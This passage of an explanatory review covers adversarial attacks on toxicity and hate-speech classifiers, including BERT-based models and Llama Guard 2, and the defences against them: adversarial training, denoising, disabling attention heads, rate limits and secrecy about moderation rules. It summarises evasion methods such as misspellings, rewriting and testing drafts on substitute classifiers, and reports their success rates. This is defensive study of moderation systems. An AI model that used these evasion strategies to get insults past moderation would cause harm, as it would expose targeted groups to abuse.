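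Becker and colleagues repeated the check with only 10 texts per attack and target. They found that 70% to 100% of the texts with character or word edits stayed equally hateful, similar to what Shen's group had found. For rewritten texts, the share was 30% for Perspective (35% in Shen's check), 80% for TweetHate (39% in Shen's) and 70% for OpenAI's newer model (44% in Shen's, which used the older model). With so few texts, chance could explain much of the disagreement, and so could different judgments about what counts as hateful.

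They suggest that rewriting removes hate partly because the language model used has had safety training. An attacker with a less restrained model might keep more of the hate, so the 0.29 for Perspective may reflect that particular model more than rewriting in general.

The replication also suggests that unrestricted TextFooler's 99% success rate against OpenAI's newer model is too high. Only seven of the ten rated texts still attacked the same group, and Becker and colleagues argue that the classifier was "plausibly correct" not to flag texts that no longer clearly did so. Correcting for this lowers the success rate to about 69%, compared with about 83% for the restricted attack, whose ten rated texts all stayed equally hateful.

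On a site that bans all insults, however, the classifier should still flag a comment that no longer names the group but contains "blorp".

### What TaeBench threw away

Zhu and colleagues filtered their altered texts before using them to test moderation systems. They kept 264,672 of the 936,742 texts, or 28%. They also had people rate 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts remaining | Still toxic, by human rating | Natural, by human rating |
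|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the attacks | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After a naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After a toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The filters discarded 72% of the attacks' apparent successes, but many of those texts could still work as insults. More than two-thirds of them were exact duplicates. The grammar and naturalness filters removed about 73,000 more, but an ungrammatical insult can still hurt people, and removing these texts did not make the remaining ones any more likely to be toxic.

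Only the last filter checked for toxicity. It kept a text if two models, a prompted language model and a specially trained classifier, both labeled it toxic. The human ratings imply that about 48,000 of the texts entering this stage were harmless, and that about 15,000 harmless texts remained afterward. The filter therefore removed some 33,000 harmless texts, but it removed 137,000 texts in total, so roughly three-quarters of the removed texts were probably toxic. These estimates are rough because each set of ratings covers only 200 texts.

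When a model is used to check whether altered texts are still toxic, it also discards any insult that both it and the original classifier misclassify as harmless. This filter may therefore remove some of the most effective attacks, which would make the remaining texts an easier test of a moderation system.

The 88.5% in the first row is the most useful figure for adjusting success rates that researchers report without any filter. About one apparent success in nine was no longer toxic, so a reported rate of 80% would really be about 71%. Even 71% may be too high, because the raters used a broad definition of toxicity that included non-explicit questions about sex. The share of apparent successes that are no longer toxic also varies too much between attacks for one correction to fit them all. In Shen's experiment, it ranged from zero for one mixture of character and word edits to about two-thirds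 for rewriting.

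## Defences against an attacker with weak feedback

Platforms can train a classifier to recognize disguised insults and make it harder for users to learn from flags. Training on altered text recovers much of the lost recall in published tests, but few of those tests let the attacker respond to the improved classifier. Restricting feedback hinders people who experiment with live posts, but it does little against someone who prepares each message on a substitute classifier and posts it once.

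### Training on altered text

In adversarial training, the defender adds altered texts to the classifier's training data with their original labels. If the training data includes both "you are a blorp" and "you are a bolrp", each marked toxic, the classifier can learn that both are insults.

Kurita and colleagues retrained the classifiers from their 2019 experiment on training comments altered by the attacker's program, with the same toxic lexicon and the same kinds of edit. They then tested the classifiers on altered comments. The table shows recall on altered text before and after retraining, and includes two other defences, a denoising model and an ensemble.

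| Classifier | Wikipedia comments, before | After | Tweets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.344 | 0.632 | 0.246 | 0.408 |
| fastText | 0.485 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.540 |
| ELMo | 0.569 | 0.696 | 0.350 | 0.579 |
| BERT | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.342 | 0.446 |
| Denoising model | 0.597 | 0.733 | 0.388 | 0.596 |
| Ensemble of BERT and the denoising model | 0.725 | 0.799 | 0.404 | 0.604 |

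After the training, BERT's recall on the altered Wikipedia comments rose from 0.604 to 0.765, about halfway back to the 0.914 it reached on unaltered text. Part of the gain came from flagging more comments, both toxic and harmless. The F1 scores imply that about 59% of BERT's flags on altered comments were correct before the training and 51% afterwards. But BERT also became better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones. Given one of each, it scored the toxic one higher 94% of the time, up from 90%.

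The training only slightly worsened performance on unaltered comments. BERT's recall fell from 0.914 to 0.904, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 55% to 51%.

These tests favoured the defence, because the defender knew which 50,000 words the attacker would target and how the program would disguise them. Kurita and colleagues call this a major limitation, since attackers can easily change their word list. They also doubted that a classifier could always learn a general pattern from such edits. Swapping two letters changes each word's fragments differently, so a model like fastText may learn little from one scrambled insult that helps it recognise another. They never tested the retrained classifiers on a new word list or a new kind of edit, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain if the attacker adapted.

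### Restoring words from context

The denoising model is designed to recover words that an attacker has disguised. Kurita's group took ordinary web pages and news comments, altered 70% of the words, hid some others, and trained a network to predict the originals. The network uses each word's letters and the words around it.

Context matters because some disguises are real words. If someone writes "blurb" for "blorp", a spelling checker would leave it alone. The denoising network can learn that "blurb" is probably a disguise in "you are a blurb" but probably isn't in "the blurb on the back cover". The toxicity classifier then uses the network's internal representation of each word, so it doesn't need a corrected version of the comment.

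This defence requires the defender to know the kinds of edit but not the attacker's word list. That is an advantage because there are a limited number of ways to alter a word and leave it readable. However, the experiment trained and tested the network on the same kinds of edit.

Without adversarial training, the denoising model had higher recall than BERT on Wikipedia comments with only character edits (0.642 vs. 0.608) but lower recall on those with only distractor text (0.810 vs. 0.882). With both kinds of edit, the two models had almost the same recall on the Wikipedia comments, but the denoising model had higher recall on the tweets. It was also slightly better at ranking toxic texts above harmless ones in both collections. Kurita's group tried to combine the two models' strengths by averaging their probabilities in an ensemble.

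After adversarial training, the ensemble reached a recall of 0.799 on the Wikipedia comments, the best result in the experiment. About 52% of its flags were correct, roughly the same as for BERT alone, so the extra recall was a real improvement. The ensemble's recall of 0.725 without adversarial training is less impressive, because only about half of its flags were correct, compared with nearly 60% for either model alone. The trained ensemble caught only two more of the 240 offensive tweets than the denoising model alone.

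### Retraining against stronger attacks

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, tested adversarial training against their attack ToxicTrap, which uses a classifier's scores to select words to misspell or replace with synonyms. ToxicTrap succeeded 72% of the time against a BERT model that sorts tweets into harmless, offensive and hateful. The attack still had access to the model's scores after retraining, but its success rate fell to 11% when the model was trained on ToxicTrap's own output and to 6% when it was trained on the output of five other attacks instead.

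Rerunning ToxicTrap against the new classifier is a tougher test than Kurita's, because the attack can search for that classifier's remaining weaknesses. But the attack's method stayed the same. The published reruns on the tweet classifier used only the faster searches. A determined attacker would surely try the slower search, which keeps several candidate versions at once. Against the original classifier, it succeeded 90% of the time, using about nine times as many queries.

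The 6% result suggests that the defence can carry over to an attack not used in training. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that ToxicTrap may share underlying patterns with the five attacks that were, which would make it less novel to the classifier than an unrelated attack.

Training on the five attacks also lowered average recall across the three categories from 0.71 to 0.64 on unaltered tweets. The average weights each category equally, and the test set has only 145 hateful tweets, so 30 extra mistakes on those would account for the whole fall. Some of the mistakes might be harmless in practice, because a platform could still remove a hateful tweet labelled as merely offensive, even though that label counts against recall.

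Zhu and colleagues retrained Detoxify and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with their TaeBench collection. They also measured false alarms on harmless texts that an attack program had altered to look toxic.

| Classifier | Extra training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT | Altered toxic texts | 14.6% | 75.1% |
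| DistilBERT | Altered toxic and harmless texts, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify | None | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Detoxify | Altered toxic texts | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Detoxify | Altered toxic and harmless texts, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% |

When all the altered examples in training are toxic, a classifier may learn to treat odd wording itself as a sign of toxicity. Detoxify's false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 23% after such training. Adding an equal number of altered harmless texts lowered it to 4% and kept the gain on toxic texts. Any platform that trains on disguised insults should probably do the same, because plenty of people use odd spellings for innocent reasons.

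DistilBERT's improvement looks larger than it is because its initial performance was bound to be poor. The researchers had made the altered texts by fooling classifiers that included another DistilBERT model trained on the same Jigsaw comments.

The same 25 versions of published attacks produced both the training texts and the test texts, and nobody ran new attacks against the retrained classifiers. This limitation matters less for an attacker who never queries the target, because they can't see that it has changed and may go on preparing messages with the same substitute and the same edits. But they could also switch to something that none of the 25 versions does, such as the changes in visual appearance that got past most moderation systems in the test by Yang's group.

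### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to repair classifiers without retraining them. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa contain attention heads, small components that each control how information from one word affects the processing of another. In the versions they tested, which have 144 heads each, they switched off one head at a time and checked whether the model then classified more of the attacked texts correctly.

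In two cases, switching off a single head greatly raised accuracy on attacked text. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments rose by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. Llama Guard 2's accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements rose by 37.3 points, from 3.3% to 40.6%.

The RoBERTa result has almost nothing to do with evasion, because most of the attacked Jigsaw comments were harmless ones altered to look toxic. In a further test, the researchers switched off two heads and varied the share of toxic comments. Accuracy on attacked texts rose by 87.1 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by only 9.9 points when 90% were.

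We can use these two figures to separate the groups. If accuracy rises by H points on harmless texts and T points on toxic ones:

0.9 × H + 0.1 × T = 87.1

0.1 × H + 0.9 × T = 9.9

The solution is H ≈ 97 and T ≈ 0. It predicts a gain of 48.5 points for an even mixture, close to the 48.6 the researchers measured. So switching off the heads corrected nearly all the false alarms but caught almost none of the disguised insults.

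Switching off these heads also made RoBERTa worse at recognizing ordinary insults. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report a loss of at most 0.6 points on unaltered Jigsaw comments, but only about 8% of those comments are toxic. When they raised the share to 90%, the loss was 36.9 points, which works out to about 41 points on the unaltered toxic comments alone. They conclude that these heads detect toxicity selectively, which makes switching them off an odd defence against people trying to get insults past the classifier.

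The method looks more useful on ToxiGen, where the same calculation gives gains of about 40 points for RoBERTa and 13 for BERT on disguised toxic statements, with little loss on unaltered text. Adversarial training still did better overall, raising RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked statements to 59%, compared with 30% for switching off heads. The 37.3 points for Llama Guard 2 are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't separate toxic from harmless texts or measure the loss on unaltered ones.

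The paper also tested the chosen heads on attacked texts that hadn't been used to choose them, and the results agreed within one point, which rules out a fluke of the sample. But it never reran the attack on a model with those heads switched off, so the defence might still fail against an attacker who adapts. The attack uses gradients, and it could have followed the modified model's gradients instead.

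### Substitutes that help the defender

Defenders can also learn from substitute classifiers. Zhu's group used their own classifiers to prepare altered texts, then used those texts to strengthen Detoxify. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) used a copy of Perspective to find out why Perspective missed certain offensive posts.

"Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity" defines veiled toxicity as offensive language that existing tools miss, such as coded words, new spellings and subtle prejudice. The study collected about 3,000 posts that annotators considered offensive to some group but that Perspective scored, on average, no higher than random Reddit comments. It then trained a BERT model on 12,000 posts labelled to match Perspective's answers, so 2,000 of the veiled posts were labelled harmless. Like Perspective, the model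 missed veiled toxicity, recognizing 97.2% of overtly offensive posts in the test set but only 1.2% of veiled ones.

Having a copy let the researchers examine the training data, which is secret for Perspective itself. They looked for the training examples that had done most to make the copy call 100 known veiled posts harmless. The method compares gradients: a training post is suspect if a training step on it would also push the copy towards the wrong answer on a known veiled post. Of the 2,000 strongest suspects, 961 were veiled posts, compared with about 400 expected from a random choice.

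| Correction to the copy's training labels | Veiled posts recognized | Harmless posts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Correct the wrong labels among the 2,000 suspects | 37.5% | 97.6% |
| Mark all 2,000 suspects as offensive | 51.1% | 87.6% |
| Correct every veiled post | 76.0% | 94.8% |

Marking all the suspects as offensive avoids human labelling, but more than half of them were harmless. False alarms on harmless posts rose from 0.4% to 12.4%, which would be far too high for automatic removal. Having people check the suspects first gives a smaller gain but harms innocent users much less.

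The search was easier than it would be on a real platform. One in five posts labelled harmless contained veiled toxicity, and Han and Tsvetkov note that the share would be tiny in a random sample of social media. They also improved only their copy of Perspective, and they didn't test it against anyone changing posts to evade it. Still, the method suits a platform that has just discovered a new code word. If moderators find a few posts that use "teapot" to mean "blorp", they can look for other training posts that led the classifier to treat them as harmless.

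### Making flags less useful

The defences described so far change the classifier. A platform can also change what users learn from it, and how much this helps depends on how the attacker works.

| Measure | Someone testing edits with live posts | Someone copying a public scoring service | Someone who never queries the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slow each search | Slow the collection of answers | Limit only the number of finished messages |
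| Detecting near-identical posts | Exposes the search | Does little if the texts all differ | Can catch one message posted many times |
| Linking accounts | Makes flags add up across accounts | Stops extra accounts from adding to the quota | Makes failed messages add up |
| Delaying or withholding notices | Weakens the signal | Does nothing while the service still answers | Doesn't affect preparation |
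| Frequent retraining | Makes earlier answers out of date | Makes the copy out of date | Helps if the new classifier catches the edits in use |

Rate limits work best when the attack needs far more posts than an ordinary user would write. A limit of 50 comments a day would bother few people, but the strongest direct attack on Perspective in the HateBench experiment needed an average of 329 queries per text, which would take nearly a week. The limit has to apply to the person, because someone with ten accounts can post 500 comments a day. Platforms can link a person's accounts by device, address or timing, but they may then mistake people who share a computer or a library's internet connection for one person.

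A search also produces dozens of versions of one comment that differ by a word or a few letters. A platform could detect this by comparing each new post with the user's recent ones and looking for a run of near-copies after a flag. A single near-copy should not count against anyone, because Coral's warning invites the writer to revise a comment, and a person who softens an insult and tries again is doing what the site asked.

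Delaying feedback gives limited protection because an attacker can test several posts at once. If each answer arrives the next morning, a search that would take minutes with instant answers takes days when versions are posted one at a time, but the attacker can post several in one evening and wait for all the answers together. Withholding notices altogether is most likely to fool users who never think to check whether their posts are visible. A determined evader can check from a second account or ask a friend to look.

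These measures don't hinder an attacker who tests every draft against a substitute classifier on a home computer and posts only the final version, because that attacker sends the platform no near-copies and stays within any reasonable limit on submissions. To stop that first post, the platform needs a classifier that recognizes the edit.

A platform has a better chance of catching later uses of a disguised insult than the first. Readers who understand the insult can report it, and moderators can add it to the training data. If hundreds of people copy one successful spelling, the platform may catch most of them after the first few reports. Retraining on the old data alone would probably achieve much less, since the new classifier would rely on the same familiar insults and miss the same disguises. Even good retraining may help only temporarily, as the increasingly complex spellings on Instagram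 suggest.

### Reasons, appeals and secrecy

X's programmers withheld their moderation prompts to make the system harder to game, and the same reasoning applies to scores, thresholds and weights. A platform gains little by making any of these public.

Someone whose post is removed for saying "my neighbour called me a blorp" needs to know that software classified it as an insult. Otherwise they can't sensibly rephrase it or explain the mistake to a moderator. European law gives many users a right to reasons for such decisions and to an appeal. A notice that identifies the rule but not the word that triggered the removal reveals little that an evader couldn't guess.

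The platform there can delay the notice only by delaying the removal, because the notice is due by the time the restriction takes effect. That keeps the evader uncertain for longer, but it also leaves the insult visible to its target.

When a platform keeps its moderation rule secret, some users are harmed more than others. A group that shares spellings and compares results can work out much of the rule, whereas a harmless user who posts alone can learn only from their own removals. Research on loans and admissions suggests that secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate, so a platform that accepts this unfairness to secure its classifier may still lose accuracy.

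### How secrecy can harm the institution

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who change their behaviour to get a better result. Most research on it assumes that these people know the decision rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people must estimate the rule from examples, such as which of their friends got a loan.

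Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 60. Anyone can add up to 20 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, and will do so if they expect it to get them approved, so the lender sets the cutoff at 80. If the cutoff is public, everyone with a true score of 60 or more reaches it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the lender keeps the bar secret and applicants estimate it at 78. Those with true scores from 60 to 78 raise them to 78. Those between 78 and 80 think they already qualify and do nothing. The lender rejects all of them, although every one deserved a loan and the estimate was off by only two points. An estimate of 82 does much less damage. Only applicants between 60 and 62 lose out, because they think they can't reach the bar and don't try.

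Ghalme and colleagues call the difference in errors the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is secret − error rate when it is public

They prove that keeping the rule secret increases the error rate whenever the share of people whose result changes under secrecy is more than twice the error rate under a public rule. Each changed result either creates an error or corrects one, and secrecy can't correct more errors than the public rule makes. For example, if the public rule is wrong for 5% of people and secrecy changes the result for 12%, secrecy corrects at most 5% and creates errors for at least 7%. They also prove that everyone whose result changes would be accepted under the public rule and is rejected under the secret one. Some of those people deserved rejection, so secrecy can also reduce the error rate.

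The researchers then simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had only a few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when they had 4,096. With very few examples, secrecy caused roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a public rule to be rejected. Applicants with few connections on the site were especially disadvantaged because they had fewer results to learn from.

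This doesn't mean that platforms should publish their toxicity classifiers. The theory starts from a rule already designed to withstand gaming, like the lender's bar of 80. If the lender had ignored gaming and announced a bar of 60, everyone with a true score of 40 or more would have got a loan. A classifier that "bl0rp" can defeat is much more like the bar of 60, and secrecy may well protect it. The applicants were also simulated, and a comment has no obvious equivalent of a credit score that everyone can raise by the same amount.

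An institution that hides its rule also becomes less able to predict how people will respond, and this lesson does carry over to comment platforms. Someone writing a harmless comment may put asterisks in a word because they believe the software will flag it. If the platform has trained its classifier on disguised insults, the asterisks could get the comment flagged. Similarly, one applicant in the loan simulation would have been approved as she was, but she guessed the rule wrongly from her neighbours' rejections, changed her details and was turned down.

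Frequent retraining may make this worse. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so when γ is near 1, people keep responding to rules that the institution dropped long ago. In the worst case, secrecy can multiply the institution's mistakes by a factor that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). That expression is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

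These are worst-case bounds, not forecasts, and the model assumes that people know the earlier classifiers exactly. Users of a social network know much less. Platforms retrain because it makes an evader's knowledge out of date. But a platform that changes its classifier every week without explanation should expect some harmless users to keep avoiding words it no longer flags.

A platform can disclose some facts about its classifier and withhold others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that partial disclosure is sometimes the most accurate policy, and suggests that a lender might tell clients which factors it ignores. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains why neither full disclosure nor secrecy is always better. Secrecy can protect an institution from the worst cases an opponent could arrange, but it also weakens the institution's influence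 over how everyone else behaves. If a platform's classifier can distinguish quoting an insult to report it from using one, the platform could announce that such quoting is allowed. This would let harmless users know that they needn't disguise the word, without telling evaders anything about which spellings get through.
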